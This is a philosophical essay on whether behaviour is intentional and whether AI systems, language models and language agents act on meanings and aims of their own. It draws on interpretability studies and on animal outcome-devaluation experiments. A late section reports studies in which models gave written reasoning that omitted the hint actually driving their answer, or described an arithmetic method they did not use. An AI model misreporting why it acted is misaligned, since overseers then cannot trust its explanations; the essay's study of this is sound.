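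Behaviour can match a plan exactly and still not be intentional. In another of Di Nucci's cases, Ian's bullet follows the exact path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero guides it from halfway to the target. The result would change if Ian's plan changed, but the superhero controls the bullet. Likewise, if a remote operator steered the delivery robot by reading its planned route from a screen, the robot's movements would match its plan without being under its control. The system that has the plan has to adjust the behaviour to the plan itself, which again raises the question of what belongs to the agent.

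### Commitment to a plan

The conditions so far don't explain what is wrong when the courier turns into the depot, since her steering was sensitive to the road and under control. Michael Bratman's account of intention helps explain it. On his account, an intention settles what to do and lets a person coordinate other plans around it, which works only if the person doesn't keep reconsidering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between holidays in Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach. They may find both equally attractive, but once they intend to go to Daytona Beach, the choice is settled and they can book a hotel. The courier intended to go home. Turning into the depot conflicted with that intention, and she would have ridden on if she had noticed.

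Cohen and Levesque define intention as choice with commitment. An agent with a persistent goal keeps that goal until it believes it has reached it or never can. To intend an action, the agent must also be committed to doing it while believing that it is about to do it, which rules out doing it by accident. They discuss the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's case of a man who intends to kill his uncle and is so agitated on the drive there that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Although the man was committed to killing his uncle, he did not intend this act.

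Chisholm's case also shows that commitment can't replace guidance. In Di Nucci's similar version of the climber story, the climber already intends to drop his partner and is unnerved by the intention itself. Intentional actions don't always need a prior plan either, since the courier may swerve round a puddle on purpose without one. Commitment matters most for actions that take time, such as delivering a parcel, where an agent has to keep working towards a goal while circumstances change.

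The utilisation patient seems to lack this. If he has just drunk a glass of water and isn't thirsty, pouring another serves no obvious aim of his. The jug's function guides his movements, but he isn't trying to achieve anything with it. Whether we call the pouring intentional depends partly on how much we require of an intentional action. He does more than the climber, whose hand merely slipped, but less than someone who pours water for a guest.

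### Where is the agent?

David Velleman thought that even a complete list of such conditions might leave something out. In the standard story, a belief and a desire cause an intention, which causes a movement. All of this happens inside a person, but the person doesn't seem to do anything. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), he called this the problem "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

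Velleman looked for something within the mind that plays the agent's role, rather than treating agents as a further kind of cause. That role is to consider possible motives and support some of them over others. He proposed that a desire to act in accordance with reasons plays it. When the courier is tired but rides on because she promised to deliver the parcel today, this desire adds its strength to the better reason. The desire played no part in the climber's slip, so the account correctly implies that the slip wasn't intentional. Bratman gives a similar role to the plans and policies that settle where a person stands.

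A critic can ask why one more desire should count as the agent when the others didn't. Velleman's best answer is that this desire counts because of its role in weighing the others, not because of its strength or what it is made of. That is plausible for people who deliberate, but too demanding for animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that beings incapable of intentional action may still show genuine agency.

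Others reject the standard story. Chisholm held that the agent causes the action directly, in a way that does not reduce to events in the agent's mind. His view includes the agent by definition, but it gives us no way to tell whether the climber caused his hand to open. In *Agency and Alienation*, Jennifer Hornsby argues that we should recognise the agent's place in the world she lives in rather than look for her among the workings of the mind. This suits everyday explanation, where we say that the courier turned and don't ask which part of her did it. But it offers little help with an unfamiliar system such as the robot, because we don't yet know whether it is an agent.

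Pereboom is cautiously sympathetic to the general objection but distinguishes it from his own argument about free will, which opposes the view that free decisions are events that earlier events leave undetermined. He argues that if everything about the agent beforehand leaves the decision open, nothing about the agent settles what the agent decides. Irruption theory faces the same difficulty.

The simplest reply to Velleman is that the agent hasn't disappeared. A stomach and its enzymes carry out digestion, but the animal is still digesting. Similarly, the courier's turning may consist in her belief and intention guiding her arms. This seems right, but people digest without meaning to, so a process inside an agent isn't necessarily something the agent does on purpose. The reply works only for processes that are connected with the agent's aims and under the agent's control. Potter and Mitchell's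 appeal to the whole organism needs the same condition, because the climber is a whole organism too.

### Guided by content in the right way

A defender can accept all these verdicts but deny that the climber is a counterexample, by restricting acting on meaning to behaviour that content guides in the right way. The courier's intention represents the parcel as delivered. That content sets the standard of success, and she corrects her route to meet it. The climber's fear was insensitive to almost everything in his thought, so it is natural to deny that he acted on what the thought meant.

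This would be empty if "in the right way" meant only "in whatever way makes the behaviour intentional". But the cases suggest a definition that doesn't mention intentional action:

1. One of the system's states represents an outcome to bring about.
2. If the state had represented a different outcome, the system would have made a different movement, suited to that outcome.
3. While the movement is under way, the system itself corrects it by that standard.

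The climber fails the second and third conditions. The Stroop students' delay fails all three, because it did not serve any outcome they were trying to bring about. Ian and the remotely steered robot fail the third, because someone else makes the corrections. The definition can therefore be wrong about a case, so it is more than a redescription.

Two climbers can have the same belief and the same desire, and the content of those thoughts can affect how each one's hand moves, yet one opens his hand on purpose while the other's hand slips. They differ in how the thoughts produce the movement. A defender who builds the right connection into the phrase "acting on meaning" has added a requirement of guidance to the original claim, and so concedes that being caused by meaning is not enough to make behaviour intentional. Potter and Mitchell's view that a system driven by meaning thereby acts for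 reasons needs the same correction.

Guidance gives meaning an important role, since the corrections have to follow what the state represents. But guidance may not be enough for everything we call intentional. The courier who turns into the depot might meet all three conditions, because a habit could represent the depot as the place to reach and correct her steering accordingly. To exclude her turn, the defender has to add that the outcome must fit what she is committed to, and that she would stop if she noticed it didn't.

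The definition also assumes that the guiding state has content of its own. A guided torpedo corrects its course toward a target that someone else chose, and would go elsewhere if they had chosen another. If content that comes from someone else is enough, the torpedo acts intentionally. If it isn't, the defender needs both guidance and content that belongs to the system itself, and having one doesn't guarantee the other. The overheated robot fails the definition whatever C means, because nothing in it was guiding the wheels when they turned. A working robot might meet the definition, and one test is to make its goal worthless and see whether it still heads there, as psychologists do with rats.

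## Whether language models work on meaning, and whether it is theirs

A language model is an artificial neural network that developers train to predict text. Like the trained delivery robot's network, it has no written rules that researchers could read to find out whether it responds to what words mean or only to their form. Researchers therefore change the states inside the network and see how its output changes. These experiments can show a lot about what guides the output, but whether the meaning is the model's own is a separate question.

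### From words to numbers

A language model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) traces this use of vectors to the distributional hypothesis, the idea that the contexts in which a word occurs can represent its meaning. In the simplest version, one number in the vector for "dog" might record how often "dog" occurs near "bark". Words that occur in similar contexts then have similar vectors. Newer models learn their vectors by predicting words instead of counting them, but their initial training still uses only information about how words are distributed in text.

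A fixed vector can't distinguish a river bank from a bank that lends money. The transformer, a type of network that researchers introduced in 2017, deals with this by mixing each word's vector with the vectors of the words around it. Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, one for water and one for money, and that "bank" was (1, 1), "river" was (2, 0) and "loan" was (0, 2). To decide how much weight each word gets, the model multiplies two vectors number by number and adds the results:

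- "bank" with itself: 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2
- "bank" with "river": 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2

The weights are equal, so the new vector for "bank" is halfway between the two, at (1.5, 0.5). Next to "loan" it would be (0.5, 1.5). In a real model, each vector has thousands of numbers, most with no clear meaning of their own, and training adjusts how the vectors are mixed. Components called attention heads do the mixing, and each of the model's many layers has many of them. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next.

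### Reading a state and changing it

A state inside a model might correlate with a subject and still have no effect on the output. To test for an effect, researchers run the model on one text and save the state. Then they run the model on a second text, replace the corresponding state with the saved one, and see whether the output changes to fit the first text. They can also switch off part of the model and see which abilities the model loses.

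Othello-GPT is a well-known early case. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this small network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could work out from its internal states which squares held black or white discs. When they altered a state so that it stood for a disc of the other colour, the network's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

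### Two ways to copy a word

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) used these methods to separate the form of words from their meaning. They studied how models copy text from earlier in a passage. A person can copy a meaningless string only letter by letter, but can copy a sentence in a familiar language several words at a time. They looked for both ways of copying in four models with about seven or eight billion parameters each.

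They gave a model some random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Then they repeated the random tokens and the "w". A model that copies should continue with "ax". Next they replaced everything in the first half, so that there was nothing left to copy, and restored the output of one attention head at a time from the intact run. They restored it at the position just before "w", where the next token due was "w" and not "ax". A head that made "ax" more likely from there must have been carrying information about more than the next token, and probably about the whole word. The score for each head was an average over 1,024 names and phrases:

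Concept score = average of [P(second token, head restored) − P(second token, head not restored)]

A similar score, computed on random tokens, identified token heads, which copy one token at a time. Few of the highest-scoring token heads were also among the highest-scoring concept heads. Token heads attended to the next token, while concept heads attended to the end of the next word.

The researchers then switched off each kind of head while the model copied or translated lists of ten words. The table gives the results for Meta's Llama 2 model.

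| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Mostly unaffected | Much worse |

Without 32 of its token heads, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines". Feucht and colleagues compare the model to a patient whom neuropsychologists described in 1966, who after a brain injury read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

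In the most telling test, the researchers moved a meaning between languages. The model translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian in one run and a different word from Japanese into Chinese in another. When the researchers moved the output of the concept heads from the first run to the second, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". Moving the output of another group of heads changed the language of the answer but not the concept.

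The separation is not perfect. Switching off token heads gave less clear results in Pythia, the model with the least training, and some heads attended both to the next token and to the end of the word. The two routes were also harder to separate for single-token words.

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported related findings for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same internal features for smallness and for opposites across all three languages, along with features specific to each language. In another test, it completed a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. So its internal representation of a word for the end of the line was already shaping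 the words before it.

### Good predictions from a wrong map

Other experiments show that a model can predict very well without the internal representation one would expect. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always gave legal turns. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it included nonexistent streets that passed over other streets. The networks also did much worse when a detour forced them off the expected route, a situation in which the courier's knowledge of the town helps her.

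In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets well. When they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, the law of gravity that best fitted its answers made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. Newton's law would have given the same orbits and also the right forces. The study also found that networks trained on Othello tended to treat different positions alike if those positions allowed the same next moves, which complicates the account of Othello-GPT.

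In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues found a similar gap in conversation when they tested seven language models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time, but they often failed to recognise examples of them or to produce their own. One model correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

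These failure rates may be out of date, since stronger models have appeared, and the networks in both of Vafa's studies were much narrower than a general language model. The results still limit what one can conclude from a successful swap, because a network may contain a state that tracks the discs on a board and use it for only some purposes. The courier's belief about the bridge guides much more than her route. If a model's state affects only one type of answer, it is a much more limited counterpart to her belief, even if it controls that answer perfectly.

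### What a swap leaves open

The translation experiment refutes the simple view that language models respond only to the shapes of words. The Spanish and Chinese words for "child" look nothing alike, yet one internal state can lead to either. The state therefore works like the group of patterns that realised "bridge closed" in the delivery robot, where the details could vary without changing the route.

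But every swap changes both the numbers in a state and what they stand for, so Fodor's formality argument applies here too. The experiment shows that a state tracking a subject controls the output, but not that it does so because of its meaning.

Dretske would instead ask whether the state gained its influence during training because of what it indicated. Feucht and colleagues followed two of their models through training. In one, some heads that ended up copying whole words had started out copying single tokens. This shows when the heads changed but not why. A likely explanation is that tracking whole words improved the model's predictions. If so, a word's meaning helps explain the state's role, just as indicating food helped explain the role of the rat's internal state.

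Showing what the state is about requires a further argument, as it does for any network that has learned only to predict text. The state might be about children, or only about a family of words, since "child", "niño" and "bambino" appear in similar contexts.

### The vector grounding problem

This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. He imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up one string of characters leads only to more characters, without end. Symbols in a computer, such as link 14 in the robot's four-line program, also seem to lead only to other symbols.

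Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that replacing symbols with vectors doesn't help by itself. They discuss the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment, in which two people stranded on neighbouring islands telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both people. Its replies may be sensible even when they write about coconuts, but it has never seen a coconut, and its signals don't seem to be about coconuts.

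Part of the trouble is that "grounding" has several meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

- referential grounding, which connects a representation with a thing in the world;
- sensorimotor grounding, which connects it with representations of sights, sounds and movements;
- relational grounding, which connects it with other words;
- communicative grounding, in which speakers establish what they both mean;
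- epistemic grounding, which connects it with a store of information.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds connect representations with more representations. An image of a dog inside a machine raises the same question as the word "dog": what makes it about dogs? Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but says the problem is still unsolved.

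The structure of a model's states may match the structure of something in the world, but that isn't enough for the states to refer to it. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave language models a few colour names with the codes that computers use for those colours, such as 255, 0, 0 for red. The largest model they tested, GPT-3, could then give fairly good codes for other colours, although it had learned only from text. Its states seem to have a structure that corresponds to the relations between colours. But unrelated things can easily have matching structures. Six colours arranged in a ring match six stops on a circular bus route, and the word "red" doesn't refer to a bus stop.

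### Reference at second hand

Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore add two conditions from theories like Dretske's and Millikan's. A state must carry information about the thing it represents through a causal connection with that thing. It must also have acquired a function through learning or selection, so that it can be wrong.

A model that learns from text has no direct contact with coconuts, but the people who wrote the text did. What they wrote depended on what coconuts are like, so the text carries information about coconuts that the model can learn. Most people know of enriched uranium only from what others have said, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. On this view, a language model's representations can be about coconuts in the same way.

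This answers an objection in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), which argues that language models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it, since any grounding they have comes from people. Their grounding may have come from people, but the courier also got the word "uranium" from other people, and her thoughts about uranium are still her own.

The second condition is harder to meet. The immediate function of a language model is to predict the next token, so a false sentence counts as correct if it is what the writer wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a further function in the training that usually follows. Developers have a model answer the same question several times, and people rank the answers by criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and developers use its predictions to adjust the first. True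 answers tend to score higher than false ones, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the model acquires the function of saying what is true. If it says something false after this training, it has failed by a standard that concerns the world and not only text.

This is a good argument, but the people who rank answers can reward only what they believe to be true. Suppose most of them think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. An answer that repeats the mistake will score higher than one that corrects it. The function might therefore be to say what they accept, which is the disjunction problem in a new form. The argument is stronger where the score doesn't depend on opinion. For example, developers also train models to write programs, and use automatic tests to check whether the programs work.

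The four models that Feucht and colleagues studied were base versions, which developers had trained to predict text but not yet trained on people's rankings. States that follow the meanings of words across languages therefore appear without the training that, on this argument, grounds them. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that for some base models the prompt can itself set a standard, as when it gives examples of colours with their codes and asks for another. But this standard lasts only as long as the prompt, and the person who writes the prompt chooses it. Even if later training gives the whole model the function of telling the truth, each state inside the model may not have a corresponding function.

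Researchers could narrow this gap by testing cases in which text and fact differ, such as a program that reverses a list but has a comment saying that it sorts the list. They could train a base model further, with a score that depends on what programs do when run, and compare the model's states before and after. If its answers depended on a state that followed the comments before this training, and on one that followed the code's behaviour afterwards, that would be good evidence that training had given the second state the function of tracking the fact.

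### Whether some words need direct contact

Harnad doesn't think a chain of testimony is enough, though he accepts in *Vector Grounding* that most words can get their meaning from other words. He and his colleagues found that someone who already knew roughly 1,000 suitable words could learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions. But those first words need direct grounding, which he describes as the ability to recognise and handle the things they refer to. "Apple" is directly grounded for someone who can pick out apples and do things with them.

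Defenders of indirect grounding point out that people who have been blind from birth know a great deal about colour from what others tell them. Harnad replies that they understand what they hear because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience. A text-only model has grounded no words in this way. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) suggests that language at a very large scale has regularities of its own, which help to explain how ChatGPT performs so well without grounding.

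Harnad admits that he only skimmed the paper by Coelho Mollo and Millière, and their disagreement is partly about what "sensorimotor grounding" means. They reject it because they take it to connect one representation with another. Harnad means the ability to deal with things in the world, such as an apple. But this ability doesn't fix reference on its own either. Someone who picks up wax apples as readily as real ones has made a mistake only if "apple" already refers to the real ones, so Harnad also needs something like a function to fix what the word refers to.

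Harnad also asks for more than reference. He complains that a model's words mean something to us but nothing *to* the model. This is close to Keshet's requirement that a state have meaning for the subject in that state. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid saying whether the models understand anything. Their argument could therefore succeed completely without answering Harnad's complaint.

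The contrast between robots and text-only systems is also less sharp than it was. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "language model" for systems that may also process images and commands for tools. Harnad would count a robot that learned to recognise and handle things by itself as a serious candidate for having meanings of its own, if its abilities came close to a person's. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a body and senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. They imagine a network that learns from complete recordings of what millions of people have seen, heard and done. It would have very rich sensory representations, but it would still only predict the next piece of a recording.

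### Meaning in the words alone

Grindrod thinks this debate has focused on the wrong kind of meaning. He doubts that language models have anything like thoughts about the world, but argues that their sentences can still be meaningful. An ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand has said nothing about Nero. A language model is different because its words depend on a language that already exists.

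Grindrod applies two theories to language models. One is the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names, on which some people introduce and maintain a name and others only pick it up. A language model could use the name "Nero" in the second way but not the first. The other is Millikan's theory, which treats words much as it treats the beaver's slap. People keep using the word "bridge" because it helps them direct one another's attention to bridges. A model that learned the word from these uses reproduces it with the same function, so its sentence "the bridge is closed" is about a bridge and is false if the bridge is open.

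This seems a better account of a model's sentences than saying they are meaningless until somebody reads them. It still has to explain why a parrot that has copied the same words doesn't mean anything by them. Grindrod can point out that a model responds to how words relate to one another, as its ability to translate shows, whereas a parrot repeats a sound.

But the account gives little support to the claim that acting on meaning is enough for original aboutness. The painted sign at the river also gets its meaning from a public language, and it has no beliefs. If only the model's words are about bridges, then the states that produce them may be about nothing, in which case the model isn't acting on the meaning of its own states.

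### No meaning from outside

Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, set a stricter standard than any of these writers. They call it the zero semantical commitment condition, and it has three parts:

1. Nobody may build meanings into the system at the start.
2. Nobody may supply meanings from outside later.
3. The system may have other resources of its own, such as sensors, ways of moving and procedures for learning, as long as these do not already involve meaning.

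Taddeo and Floridi tested eight proposals from fifteen years of research against this condition and concluded that all eight fail. Harnad's own proposal was to let neural networks learn categories from a robot's sensor data. Taddeo and Floridi imagine a robot with a camera that is supposed to learn the category "four-legged animal" this way. If people train its network with labelled examples, the category comes from those people. If the network looks for patterns without labels, designers still have to build in a tendency to notice some features rather than others, and somebody has to check whether the patterns make sense.

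Language models clearly fail this test, because people wrote the text the models learn from and other people rank the models' answers. The delivery robot with a trained network also fails, because engineers chose what to reward.

But the courier seems to fail it too. Evolution gave her a brain that readily picks out faces and moving objects, and her parents and teachers taught her what "bridge" and "closed" mean. If Taddeo and Floridi reply that her inborn tendencies are not meanings, then a network's built-in tendencies needn't be meanings either. Checking a network's patterns also doesn't put meaning into them, just as a biologist who works out what a rat's brain cell responds to doesn't make the cell respond to it.

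The condition is right for explanations of how meaning first arises, which can't start with things that already have meaning. A theory of language models that begins with human text has assumed that the text is about something. But the condition is too strict as a test of whether a system's meanings are its own. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish how a system came to have meaningful states from whether it has them. A child's thoughts about uranium would still be about uranium if all her teachers died. The corresponding test for a model is whether its states would still have a standard of correctness if nobody were left to read its output. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account they would, because the training that set the standard has already happened. On Harnad's account, the states never had a standard of their own.

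## Whether artificial agents act on aims and intentions of their own

In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether rats press a lever for the sake of the food it brings. They trained hungry rats to earn one kind of pellet by pressing and gave them another kind free. Then they took the lever away and taught some rats to dislike the earned pellets and others to dislike the free ones, by following that food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the lever was returned, the rats that disliked the earned pellets pressed it less than the others.

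No pellets dropped during this test, so the rats could not learn at the lever that pressing now brought something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced these pellets and that these pellets made them ill. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation, and behaviour that changes in this way goal-directed.

Rats don't always pass. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the food had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. For them, pressing had become a habit. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, a forum post, discusses another limit, which Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found. A rat often has to taste a food in its new condition before the change affects its pressing. For example, a rat that learned to press when hungry may keep pressing when full unless it has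 already eaten that food while full.

The habit poses a difficulty for using Dretske's account to explain action on purpose. In his account, the rat's inner state C gained control of the paw because C indicated food. That is equally true of the rat that earned 500 pellets. C still means that food is available, and its meaning still helps to explain the pressing, even though the rat no longer wants the food.

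### Two programs at the lever

A learning program that stores only how good pressing has been behaves like the rat with the habit. It adjusts the stored value after each press:

New value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

If each pellet is worth 1, the stored value climbs to about 1. If the pellets then lose all their value, nothing in the program changes, because it has no record of what pressing produces. It returns to the lever with a stored value of 1 and presses. In a test without pellets, every press earns 0 and lowers the value by a tenth, to 0.9 and then 0.81, until it falls below 0.5 on the seventh press. The value would fall at the same rate if the pellets were still good, so spoiling them makes no difference.

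Another program stores what pressing produces separately from what that is worth:

Value of pressing = probability of a pellet × value of a pellet

During training, the product is 1 × 1 = 1. When the value of a pellet drops to 0, the product becomes 1 × 0 = 0, and the program stops at once.

*Predictive representations* (2024) reviews an explanation of habits in which animals have one system that predicts outcomes and another that uses stored values, and rely on whichever is more accurate at the time. Predicting outcomes works better early on because stored values take many trials to settle. After long training, the stored values are reliable too, and the animal acts out of habit.

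A program can pass the test without planning step by step. *Predictive representations* also describes learners that store what usually follows an action in the long run, but not the steps in between. Suppose the delivery robot has learned in this way that the left fork takes it to the hospital. If the hospital cancels its orders, the robot immediately stops turning left. But if the council reroutes the road further on so that it ends at a quarry, and the robot drives only the new stretch, it will still turn left at the fork. A robot with a proper map would work out that the turn was now useless. Ida Momennejad and colleagues found in 2017 that people, too, adjust better to a change in what an outcome is worth than to a change in what leads to it.

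### Working for later rewards

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions count too many systems as agents. His example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its engineers showed it labelled pictures in 1,000 categories, each time adjusting its connections to favour the correct label. Through this training, a pattern of activity that correlated with pandas came to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. This meets Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet doesn't seem to be trying to do anything. It has a function, but so does a heart, which isn't an agent.

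Butlin contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a reward for what it does and is not told the right answer. Its outputs also change what it meets next. To do well, it has to learn that some actions are worth taking only because of where they lead. One common method corrects the estimated value Q of an action a in a situation s by this amount:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

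R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot's left fork earns 1 point and ends the trip. The right fork earns nothing but leads to a bridge, and crossing the bridge earns 10. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0 and each correction is applied in full. On the robot's first trip to the right, the correction for the right fork is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate stays at 0, but the estimate for crossing the bridge rises to 10. On the second trip, the correction for the right fork is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, which raises its estimate to 9. From then on the robot turns right, because 9 is more than 1.

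Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and counts systems that learn it as agents in a minimal sense. AlexNet can't learn it, since its labels have no effect on which picture comes next. This improves on Dretske's conditions, but the robot that prefers the right fork has stored only a number for it, and would go on turning right for a while if the delivery across the bridge became worthless. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems which use a model of their surroundings to search ahead are capable of something that may reasonably be called action for reasons. Such a system passes the devaluation test, which a minimal agent that only stores values can fail.

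Butlin reports that in 1993 Dretske himself called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, arguing that intelligence must be a product of learning and that nothing artificial could be such a product. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks five years earlier.

### A party in Smallville

Language agents are harder to place, because their behaviour comes from a model that first learned to predict text. In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that they have beliefs and desires on almost all the leading theories. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each of its characters has a file of English sentences, which starts with a job, some relationships and some goals. The system then works as follows:

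1. It adds what the character observes to the file.
2. A language model scores these memories for importance and picks out those relevant to the moment.
3. Now and then the model draws general conclusions from the memories and adds them to the file.
4. Each day the model writes a plan for the character, which it can revise if something happens.

One character's goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party. She went round the town inviting people, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their suggestions into her plans.

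On a dispositional theory, someone who wants a party is disposed to act in ways that would bring one about if her beliefs were true, and the character acted that way. Interpretationists such as Dennett and Davidson ask whether beliefs and desires make sense of what she does, and her conversations that day have little in common apart from the party. Fodor's theory requires inner states that can be true or false, that have effects, and that behave more or less as common sense expects of beliefs and desires. The sentences in her file seem to qualify, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that her language of thought is English. They accept that a system without experiences wants nothing if wanting something means being disposed to take pleasure in it. They also accept that psychofunctionalism, which defines mental states by the detailed workings of human minds, might exclude a system built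 so differently.

The agreement among theories is weaker than it looks. A sentence in a file is about a party because of what its English words mean, and the same is true of a sentence on a shopping list. The file therefore satisfies Fodor's first condition only with meaning borrowed from English, unless the model that reads it has states with their own content, which brings back the dispute about grounding. The argument from dispositions is stronger because it doesn't depend on who gave the sentences their meaning. But it should then extend to cases where the agent's instructions and its purpose differ, and we learn little from deleting "You want to hold a party" and seeing the invitations stop.

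A devaluation test would keep the instruction the same but remove the reason for carrying it out. Suppose the delivery robot now runs on a language agent, with a note in its file that reads "Take the parcel to 12 Mill Lane, so that Mrs Hall has her medicine tonight". On the way, it reads a message that Mrs Hall is in hospital and has her medicine there. An agent that continues to Mill Lane is following only the first half of the note, while one that turns back or asks the company what to do is using the purpose to decide whether the delivery still makes sense.

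### Whose aims are they?

An agent that passed might still be playing a part, since the model was trained on many stories about conscientious couriers and may be writing what such a courier would do next. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, describes a condition that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose for such cases. Something has no mental states of its own if each thing it does is explained by someone else's beliefs and desires about what it does. This condition excludes puppets and characters in novels. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it doesn't exclude language agents, because no designer had beliefs about the particular things the agent would do.

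However, the puppeteer could be the language model instead of the designer. If the model has beliefs about how the courier described in its file would behave, the courier is a puppet and the model has the mind. If the model has no beliefs, there is no puppeteer, but it is then less clear that anything in the system believes or wants anything. The condition therefore counts against the courier only if the model is a thinker, which a sceptic about AI can't assume. Butlin and a co-author have asked which thing the mind would be. An abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, names three candidates: a single running conversation, a character within one conversation, and a character that recurs wherever the model plays it.

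The philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman raises a different doubt. Radioman has an inner state that makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't want to hear anything and sees no point in turning it on. He represents an outcome and brings it about, yet he doesn't seem to want it in the way people usually want things. According to the Sorbonne Université slides, Butlin grants that Smallville's characters are agents but denies that they have desires. For desires, he requires that a system's goals feed into practical reasoning that can go well or badly, and that the system acquire and revise those goals in ways that tend to make them fit together. Smallville's characters reflect on their memories but not on their goals, which the designers fixed.

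This may seem to exclude babies, who don't revise their hunger to fit their other aims. Butlin can accept that, because he has argued elsewhere that hunger is a drive, not a desire. His condition also helps with the courier. Her employer gave her the aim of delivering the parcel, but she took it on because she wants her wages and keeps her promises, and she would drop it if it conflicted with something she cared about more. *Desire homuncularism* makes a related complaint about language models, quoting the philosopher Keith Frankish's phrase "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". A model may have extensive knowledge of medicine and Mill Lane, while its goal is still as simple as a thermostat's.

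Haidemariam's *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* takes the opposite view, that new agents form, maintain and revise their own goals. The paper offers a theory and proposes ways to measure it but reports no tests that settle the matter. Its claim is also easy to misread, because an agent that replaces "cross by the mill" with "cross upstream" has revised a goal, but only as a means to delivering the parcel. It would be much better evidence of goals of its own if the agent revised the goal of delivering the parcel because of something else it cared about.

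### Shifting answers and misleading reasons

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language agents are not normal agents, because they inherit the faults of the models inside them. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, its output is partly random, and small changes of wording can change its answer. The lack of memory is the least serious fault, since the agent's file serves as its memory and the courier also relies on a delivery list. Sensitivity to wording is more serious. If "Bridge closed" and "No way across today" lead the agent to different decisions for no good reason, something other than their shared meaning caused the difference.

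The reasons models give for their answers are also unreliable. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Anthropic researchers had also examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal features as it added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

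These results show that a model's account of why it acted needs to be supported by other evidence. The best evidence comes from changing the supposed reason and seeing whether the action changes. The models may still have had reasons, since people have reasons and sometimes misreport them too.

### What the measurements show

Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) distinguished a model's ability from how fully it uses that ability towards a goal it is given. They tested models on parts of a task, such as estimating the heights of blocks from noisy measurements, and used the results to predict how well each model would do on the whole task if it fully used its abilities. Most models did worse than predicted. Telling them to try harder helped only moderately, and models that fell short on one task tended to fall short on others.

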